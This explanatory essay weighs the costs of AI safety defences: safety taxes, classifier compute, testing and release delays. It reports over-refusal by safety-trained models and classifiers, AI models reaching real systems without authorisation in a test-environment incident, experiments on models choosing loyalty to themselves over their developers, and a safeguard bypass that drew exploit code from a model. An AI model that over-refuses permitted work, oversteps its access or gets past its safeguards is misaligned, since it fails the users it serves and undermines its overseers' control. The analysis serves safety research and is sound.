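# The cost and friction of proactive and reactive AI safety defences

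## Proactive and reactive defences and the costs they carry

Developers of AI systems use two broad kinds of defence against harm. They put proactive defences in place before an attack or failure occurs, to prevent it. They use reactive defences after they have observed one, to stop it, repair the damage or prevent a repeat. The harm may come from a person who misuses a system, for instance to write malicious software, or from the system itself when it does something nobody asked for. A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure that limits either kind of harm. Safeguards cost different people different amounts at different times, and a common worry in AI safety is that these differences lead companies to spend too little on prevention.

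The two terms come from computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain them using the history of junk email in *Wild Patterns*, a review of research on attacks against machine learning. Early filters read the text of a message, so in 2005 spammers began putting the text inside attached images, which those filters could not read. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to their images, and defenders trained new detectors on the images' visual features. This contest was reactive because each side learned from the other's last move, and new types of attack always got through at first. Before release, a proactive designer lists the likely threats, simulates the attacks, builds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process.

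Biggio and Roli recommend the proactive approach, as do most security professionals. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues argue in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that it is not always better. In their mathematical model, a defender who learns from past attacks does about as well in the long run as one who follows the best fixed plan drawn up in advance, and spends nothing on attacks that never happen.

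Writers on AI differ on which defences count as reactive. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks on models that handle both images and text, includes any check that runs during an attack, such as a test for maliciously altered images. For questions of cost, when a developer builds the check matters more than when it runs. A company that installs a filter before anyone attacks pays for it in advance and again with every request, so the filter belongs with the proactive defences.

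### Where the main measures fall

The earliest safeguard is data filtering. The developer removes documents, such as instructions for making weapons, from the training text so that the model does not learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its survey of safeguards that texts about pathogens also help with vaccines, and that removing all such texts would make the model much less useful for legitimate science. Safety training comes next. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and of refusals, or rewards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. Testers then deliberately try to break the system, which is known as red teaming, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before others find them.

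Other proactive safeguards are in place at launch and keep working afterwards. A classifier is a model or small detector that checks whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden category. When it flags one, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. Access limits restrict who can use a model and what the model can access. A developer can check customers' identities, release the model to a small group first, or run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from sensitive systems.

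Reactive defences include banning the account of a user who has broken the rules, patching the weakness that the user exploited, and rolling the product back to an earlier version. Incident response is the organised work of finding out what happened, containing it and changing the practices that allowed it. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, describes the changes it had made since and a planned independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

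Some measures are partly proactive and partly reactive. Developers have to decide in advance to log conversations, but they search the logs for patterns of misuse afterwards. Classifiers are a more important example because developers keep rebuilding them.

### A classifier before and after an attack

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to keep people from using the model's hacking skills. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls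 that required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned on July 1.

The classifier that Anthropic built before launch was a proactive defence. The retrained version is a reactive defence against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, but it is also proactive because it is in place before the next person tries that technique. Retraining also increased the ongoing friction of prevention, since the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

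It is less clear how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor after finding that every other model it tested, down to its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was assessing a flaw in its own product, though it says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them very strong.

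### Leike's three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into lost performance, extra development effort, and delayed deployment.

A performance tax exists when the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned version scores less. Leike turns the gap into money by asking how much more computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. Suppose it reaches the old standard only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one. Computing doubles, and the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (By the reckoning that makes the first case 100%, it should be 30%: three extra answers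 on a tenth of the tasks.)

The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to plain GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The training that made the model better behaved also made it easier to use, so customers wanted it.

The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that effort does not depend on model size, so the share could fall as models grow, though in practice companies put larger teams on larger models. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a raw trained model and one that is safe enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect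 the saving to last, since more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques. These figures describe the first generation of chatbots, so they are better as illustrations than as estimates of either tax in 2026.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products differed in other ways. He adds that the tax would affect even a company without rivals, since a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

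### What users pay

Leike counts a refused legitimate request as a performance tax, because the model has become worse for that customer. But the customer loses the answer, regardless of how much the company loses in sales. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks or degrades a legitimate request, or sends it to a weaker model. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch.

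Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than hold the model back until the safeguards were much better, which it thought would have taken weeks or months. This avoided what Leike calls a time-to-deployment tax, but people with questions about lab results got worse answers until August. After launch, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

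Users who cannot see when a safeguard has acted also have reason to doubt every disappointing answer. Anthropic at first planned not to tell users when it lowered the quality of Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. After an outcry, it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

Defences can also cause delays, require identity checks and reduce privacy. A language model that screens each request adds delay, while simpler detectors add very little. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version, explains that security teams and life scientists whose work the safeguards interrupt can apply to verification programmes for looser settings. The same page states that Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses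 price and data retention*, by Constellation Research, reports that customers objected to this rule. Anthropic responded with a scheme that runs the monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

### The argument from cost pressure

Put together, these costs suggest an argument that companies will prevent too little:

1. A company pays for much of its prevention early. Filtering, training and testing come before release, when the product earns nothing.
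2. It pays with certainty, whether or not anyone ever attacks.
3. It pays on all traffic. A classifier checks harmless requests along with harmful ones, and some of the harmless ones will end in false refusals.
4. It pays for repair late, and only if something goes wrong.
5. When something does go wrong, other people bear part of the loss. They may be the victims of a cyberattack, or downstream firms, which have built products on the model. Economists call such a cost an externality.
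6. A company under pressure from rivals, investors or a release date will therefore leave more to repair than would be best for everyone together.

Suppose that prevention costs *c* and would avert an incident that otherwise happens with probability *p* and does damage *L*, including repairs. Prevention is worthwhile for society as a whole if *c* < *pL*, but a company that bears only a share *s* of the damage gains from it only if *c* < *spL*. In a hypothetical example, prevention costs $1 million and would avert an incident that has a 10% chance of happening and would do $30 million of damage. The expected damage is $3 million, so prevention is worthwhile overall. But a company that would bear a quarter of the damage expects to lose only $750,000 without prevention, so it does better for itself by waiting. Its incentive to wait is stronger if it cares less about losses next year than about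 costs today.

The argument is weaker than the sum suggests, because the company does not bear all of *c* either. Users bear the burden of false refusals and identity checks. That burden comes back to the company as lost sales if customers can easily leave, but if they can't, the company may block too much rather than too little.

Researchers close to the industry also describe pressure on safety spending. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, assumes a developer that is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The developer may share its critics' fears but be unable to fall behind a rival, or it may care less than they do. According to the essay, this model fails when regulators, the public or poorly informed staff force the company to act, because it will then buy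 whatever satisfies them, which may not give the most safety for the money. The Fable 5 episode looks at least partly like this, since Anthropic thought the bypass was minor but still retrained the classifier, working closely with the government.

Several premises of the argument could be false. Prevention may cost little. The Frontier Model Forum describes linear probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activations and need less computing than a second language model, and Understanding AI reports that Anthropic has dramatically reduced the cost of its filtering. This weakens the third step, though an inexpensive classifier can still refuse legitimate users. Companies also have commercial reasons to do safety training when it improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT.

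Repair may be expensive. For more than two weeks, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 because of a bypass that the company considered minor. A company that expects such shutdowns will account for them in advance, which raises its share *s* of the loss. However, this shutdown resulted from a government order, and a company that expects no such order has less to fear from waiting.

Some harm cannot be repaired. Barth and colleagues' case for reactive security assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, so the defender survives to learn from it, and that the defender can move its budget around without penalty. Stolen credit card numbers fit the first assumption, but a biological weapon would not, and Anthropic gave the risk of catastrophe as its reason for blocking so much biology at launch. Relying on repair is a worse policy for society when harm is irreparable, but a company may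 be no less inclined to rely on it, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Any damage beyond that falls on everyone else and adds nothing to the company's own expected loss.

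## The cost of safety training, testing and delayed release

A language model's knowledge, reasoning and tendency to refuse requests all depend on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a developer trains a model to refuse, each step changes those weights to make refusal more likely. Unless the developer adds something to protect them, the weights the model uses to solve equations change too.

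*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the resulting loss, which it calls the safety tax and measures as the drop in a model's score on reasoning problems. This is the same as Leike's performance tax, except that Leike converts the drop into an amount of extra computing.

### A large loss from a short training run

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a very large loss. They took s1.1-32B, an open model that another team had trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it five times over on a set of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers. They tried two versions of the data. The reasoning in DirectRefusal is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", while the reasoning in SafeChain is long and differs from question to question. They then gave the model three tests of mathematics and science, and used a second model to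 judge its answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful prompts. Safety training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut reasoning accuracy to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model that s1.1-32B was built on scores 40.8%, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Reasoning training had also made the model less safe, raising the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

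The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so Leike's development tax was close to zero in computing terms. The performance tax was nearly half the model's score.

This is probably close to a worst case, because every training example was a refusal, with no mathematics or ordinary conversation mixed in to preserve the model's other skills. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, and they say the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own. One of the three reasoning tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. Their measure of harm is also broad. One of their examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, so part of the improvement in safety comes from refusing requests that few people would mind.

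Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using one of the science tests. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point. It lowered LIMO's score by 8 points without reducing its harmful answers at all. They suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so training on them changed it less.

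Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two methods. RPSA freezes the weights most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest, and RealSafe-R1 collects safety examples from an existing reasoning model and keeps only the good ones. *SAVeR²* selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards the model using checks with a definite result. All of these methods add development work to preserve performance, so they reduce one of Leike's taxes but increase another.

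### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses too much. This is partly due to how models represent refusal. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate search to find ten such directions in a Llama model that they had trained to refuse. For three of the ten, adding that direction alone to the model's activations on ordinary requests reduced the share it answered to below 10%. A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one presumably produces some of the same pattern, so training that strengthens the model's reaction to the pattern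 would make it more likely to refuse the harmless prompt too.

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts designed to look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used it to test three open models, each trained in three ways. One method, ORPO, shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. After ORPO, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 31.6% of the XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%, but the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded on one large test fell from 59.1% to 3.4%.

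Gemma did worse with plain fine-tuning, refusing 36.0% of the harmless prompts while 44.2% of the jailbreaks still worked. Fine-tuning on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful cut false refusals to 0.8%, but 38.6% of the jailbreaks still worked. The other models fit a simple trade-off between usefulness and robustness less well than Gemma does. Trained with the same explanations, Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.8% of the XSTest prompts and Qwen3-8B refused 24.0%, so the 0.8% depends heavily on the model.

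XSTest is designed to provoke mistakes, so the 31.6% does not predict how often such a model would turn away an ordinary customer. The methods are also hard to compare because they were trained on different data. Nguyen and colleagues used 20,000 prompts for the two kinds of fine-tuning, 16,000 of them ordinary requests. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they gave it a different set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from a safety dataset. Some of the false refusals may come from the lack of ordinary requests rather than from ORPO.

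### The computing cost of adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it to refuse anyway. Early versions used real jailbreak prompts, which take a lot of computing to find. Two newer methods, CAT and LAT, need less computing because they change the numbers inside the model instead of searching for words, but they still have to search for a damaging change at every training step.

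Researchers compare how much computation the methods need by counting passes through the model. In a forward pass the model processes an example, and in a backward pass the training software works out how to change the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one of each per update, while CAT and LAT need eleven of each. Coalson and Hong compared CAT and LAT with three methods that need less computation, using five models. One trains the model on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. Another, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random points during training, so the model learns to refuse without it. Coalson and Hong's own method does this repeatedly and removes every direction found so far. The table gives averages over the five models, and the XSTest column is calculated from the results for each model.

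| Training method | Forward and backward passes per update | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| Recovery examples | 1 + 1 | 11.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 1 + 1 | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Coalson and Hong | about 2 + 2 | 1.6% | 20.4% |
| LAT | 11 + 11 | 2.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT | 11 + 11 | 4.5% | 53.6% |

Using more computing did not reliably produce a better model. CAT used eleven times as much as DeepRefusal and did worse on both measures. Coalson and Hong's method used less than a fifth as much as LAT and did about as well against jailbreaks, with a difference small enough to be chance. However, they were testing their own method, and its training data included 200 XSTest prompts, which must have helped because they were of the same kind as the 50 different prompts in the test.

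The elevenfold cost is also eleven times a small amount, since each round of Coalson and Hong's training uses about 10,000 examples, which they consider negligible beside a full-scale fine-tuning run. For a company with millions of customers, a model that refuses a third or a half of the harmless requests that sound dangerous would probably cost more than the computing power for training.

### Two cheap measures

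Safety work can also begin earlier, while the model is still learning from general text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched every document for words on a list, and more than 90% contained too few of them to need further checking. A small classifier then examined the rest and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filter used less than 1%. That share should shrink for larger models, since training on a given text takes more computing as the model grows and filtering the text does not.

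The filter looks less negligible when measured in machine time. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts training a model of the same size on the same amount of text at about 20,000 chip-hours, so filtering would take about 14% as much machine time as training. The share is probably higher by this measure because searching for words uses ordinary processors and leaves the expensive chips idle. A developer could rent cheaper machines for that step and reuse the filtered text for later models.

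O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. The safeguard was also unusually hard to remove. An attacker who has a copy of a model's weights can train it on dangerous material. Earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, though, and no combination of defences in the study withstood an attack that used both training and prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to give trusted scientists access to the missing knowledge through a database, which would ease the Frontier Model Forum's worry that filtering harms legitimate research.

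Tice and colleagues added text instead of removing it. With help from other language models, they wrote millions of documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in invented scenarios, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which no documents had been written. Most of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

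The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal safety tax. But accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% when the documents were included throughout training. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end, that loss almost disappeared, but the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 53% to 47%. They trained each version only once, so nobody can tell how much of this is chance. They also measured hypothetical choices, made by models too weak to carry out most of the actions described.

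Adding the documents late takes very little compute. After training on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), one version received a billion more, half of them from the new documents. In proportion, that is roughly 40 chip-hours out of 20,000, not counting the work of writing the documents. This version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, nearly matching the 13.2% of the version that had seen such documents throughout. A developer could therefore try this on a model it already has. The two low-compute cases are not wholly independent, because O'Brien worked on both studies and both depend on the same small baseline model.

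### Whether the loss is inevitable

Reviewers disagree about whether safety training must lower a model's performance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call this "safety tax" inevitable and say that the remedies still leave a slight loss. Their review stops at June 2025. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, write that safety training can lower performance under particular ways of training and testing. They say developers should measure the effect on performance alongside the gain in safety rather than assume a loss.

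The evidence here favours Ulurmak and Kurban. Coalson and Hong's training cut successful jailbreaks of one recent model, Granite-4.1-8B, from 46.0% to 1.9% and left its general accuracy unchanged at 66.7%. In an older example, customers preferred InstructGPT to the unaligned original. Small losses are also hard to tell from noise. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an experiment in which changing the format of the questions moved GPT-3.5's score by a median of 6.4 points per task, more than the average loss in Tice and colleagues' study. A company still can't assume that safety training won't reduce a model's performance, so it has to test each model, which costs money.

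### What testing costs

Testing gets more expensive as models get safer, because rare failures take longer to find. Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If better training brings *p* down to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000.

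Real attempts are not independent, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, but the number of attempts matters in practice too. Coalson and Hong attacked one of their hardened models with random respellings of each harmful prompt. They succeeded on 8.4% of the prompts within 1,200 tries per prompt, and on 14.0% within 7,200. A tester who had stopped at 1,200 would have missed two-fifths of these failures. One of their attacks runs so slowly that they tried it on 100 prompts instead of 200 for their largest model.

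The machine time is affordable for small models. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to retrain a filtered model on dangerous material took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. A company preparing a launch also has to pay people to think of attacks that nobody has listed. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that a fixed set of test prompts allows fair comparisons between models, while open-ended red teaming is better at finding new kinds of failure. A careful developer therefore pays for both, and does so again for each new version, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

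### What a month is worth

The largest cost of testing may be the sales a company gives up while it waits. Suppose a new model, if released now, would lead the field for seven weeks, until a rival launches a better one on a fixed date. If the company holds the model back for a month of testing, it loses over half of that lead. It would lose all of it if it took the three months that Leike's team once needed to turn a raw model into a safe one.

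In a hypothetical example, a company hires 50 red-teamers for a month at $40,000 each and spends $1 million on computing, so the testing costs $3 million. The new model would bring in $100 million a month more than the old one, leaving $40 million after the cost of serving customers. If the launch has to wait the month for testing, the company also loses that $40 million, which brings the total cost to $43 million. At that rate, any delay longer than about two days costs more than the testing.

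Delaying a release makes prevention more expensive relative to repair. Suppose testing would avert an incident that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The testing pays for itself once the company's own share of the damage would exceed $30 million if there is no delay, or $430 million if the release is delayed by a month.

The example overstates the cost for many companies. Some customers will buy a month later instead of going to a rival, and if their purchases recover half of the lost profit, the delay costs $20 million. A company also doesn't lose a lead if its model would not have been ahead of its rivals anyway. Engineers may need part of the month for other launch work, in which case testing causes only the rest of the delay.

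Time pressure can also lead a company to spend more on safety. If the company could finish in two weeks by doubling its testing budget to $6 million, its total cost would fall from $43 million to $26 million. But extra spending can shorten the process only so much. More testers can search for failures in parallel, but the developer still has to repair what they find, then test the model again in case the repair failed or broke something else. In the small studies described above, training took minutes and filtering took a day and a half. If large models are similar, most of the delay comes from this cycle of testing and repair, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to repeat it fewer times.

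## The computing cost of checking every request

Unlike training and testing, classifiers cost money for as long as a company sells the model.

An input classifier reads each prompt. If the prompt passes, an output classifier reads the model's answer as it is generated, token by token, and can cut it off. A classifier that is itself a language model has to process much of the same text as the model it protects, so its computing cost depends mainly on its size relative to that model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that checking everything with a second model of similar ability could double the cost.

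The user may also have to wait. The first word takes longer to appear if the input classifier has to finish before the model starts, and later words take longer if the system holds text back until the output classifier has read it. The same check uses just as much computing if it runs on separate chips while the model is writing, but it may add almost no delay.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

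Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier designed to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. The classifiers follow a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to write many example prompts and answers based on the list, then trained the classifiers on them.

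A prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused so many harmless requests and used so much computing that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy. Anthropic then tested a later version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. That rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be chance.

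An extra 23.7% is a lot for a company with many customers. In the previous section's hypothetical launch, serving customers costs $60 million a month. Classifiers like these would add about $14 million a month, which is more each week than the $3 million the company spent on testing.

### A cheaper system in three steps

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed for these checks. The old output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. Anthropic first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it in batches of tokens. This step increased the computing needed by 50%, because the exchange classifier used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small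 Anthropic model, for both prompts and answers. The old system had used Haiku only for prompts and an even smaller model for answers.

The second step was a cascade. A smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the main classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second check, not a refusal. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer main classifier and better engineering would have cut compute threefold without the cascade.

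In the third step, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, the probe needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

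A probe's score can jump on a single harmless word, and one false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and they use a running average in live use. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores to make its decision. This worked better than either detector alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

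The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 (13 found) | 0.073% |
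| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in security. Red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence of an improvement when the three newer systems are combined, as they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the 2025 design. But Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the test questions between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

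The last step also increased refusals, from 0.036% to 0.050% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Some of the reduction in computing may therefore have led to more refusals of harmless requests, though the two refusal rates also come from different models and periods.

### Two baselines for the saving

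The final system is "40 times cheaper" than the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43). The 2025 design used about 29 times as much computation as the final system, and the two-stage cascade used 8 times as much.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the protected model, Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the claim that the system needs 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system should add about 0.8%. This check is rough because Anthropic measured the 23.7% on a different model. The percentage would also be higher for a smaller protected model, since the second-stage classifier would use the same amount of compute while the model itself used less.

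For the company that spends $60 million a month on serving customers, 1% is $600,000 a month. That covers only one subject area, weapons of mass destruction. A company that also wants to stop hacking or fraud may need more classifiers, although several probes can read the same activations.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the 2025 design on live traffic.

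### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

average cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector's first stage uses 0.5% as much compute as the main model, its second stage uses 50%, and the first stage escalates 5% of requests. The average is then 0.5% + 5% × 50% = 3%, compared with 50% if every request went straight to the second stage. The saving is smaller when customers send more requests that the first stage escalates. If the same detector protected a service for security researchers and escalated 20% of requests, the average would be 10.5%.

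The formula also explains why the probe saved Anthropic so much compute. On the table's scale, the newer main classifier uses about 50, a third of the old exchange classifier's 150, and the small first-stage classifier uses a third as much as the main one, or 16.7. The cascade should therefore use 16.7 + 10% × 50 = 21.7. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little. With a probe that uses almost no compute as the first stage, the total should fall to 5.5% × 50, or about 2.8. Both results are about a fifth below the table's figures, so the formula leaves out some overhead but accounts for most of the saving.

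The second stage of a cascade never checks the requests that the first stage lets through. The cost formula leaves out this weakness. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and the second confirms 95% of those, the system stops about 90%. A developer can make the first stage more sensitive, but it will then escalate more harmless requests and use more computing power.

Google uses a slightly different design. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system accepts the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone and used about a fiftieth of the computing power. Because the probe itself uses almost none, this implies that the language model checked only about 2% of prompts. Google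 has since put probes into the Gemini products that customers use.

The savings have limits. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training them on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that cope better with long prompts, but say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe depends on the activations of a particular model, so a developer has to train and test it again for each new model, which adds to the development cost even if running the probe is nearly free.

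OpenAI has used much more compute on some of its checks. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model that reasons from a written policy to decide whether content breaks it. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If that total includes running the product itself, the checks added up to 19% to the compute used for everything else, close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers.

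OpenAI also uses a cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small classifiers select what Safety Reasoner reviews. But it often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. The extra computing lets it respond faster to new problems, because changing a written policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. The 16% figure is a maximum from 2025 and covers different products and harms from Anthropic's, so it does not show that Anthropic's method would need only one-sixteenth as much computing at OpenAI.

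### How long users wait

A downstream firm that uses a model through an API usually can't read its activations, so it has to run a separate guard model to classify the text. This takes longer than using a probe, which classifies the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on one graphics card. A probe took 26 milliseconds on its own, but only 4 when it used activations that the main model had already computed.

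Smaller guard models can close some of the gap. *Opir* (2026) reports typical times of 9 to 26 milliseconds for its small classifiers on 1,024-token texts, compared with 98 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter guard model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that outputs a single token, allow or block, so nearly all its running time goes to processing the input. Excluding network delays, half of its checks took about 25 milliseconds or less, and 90% took 61 milliseconds or less.

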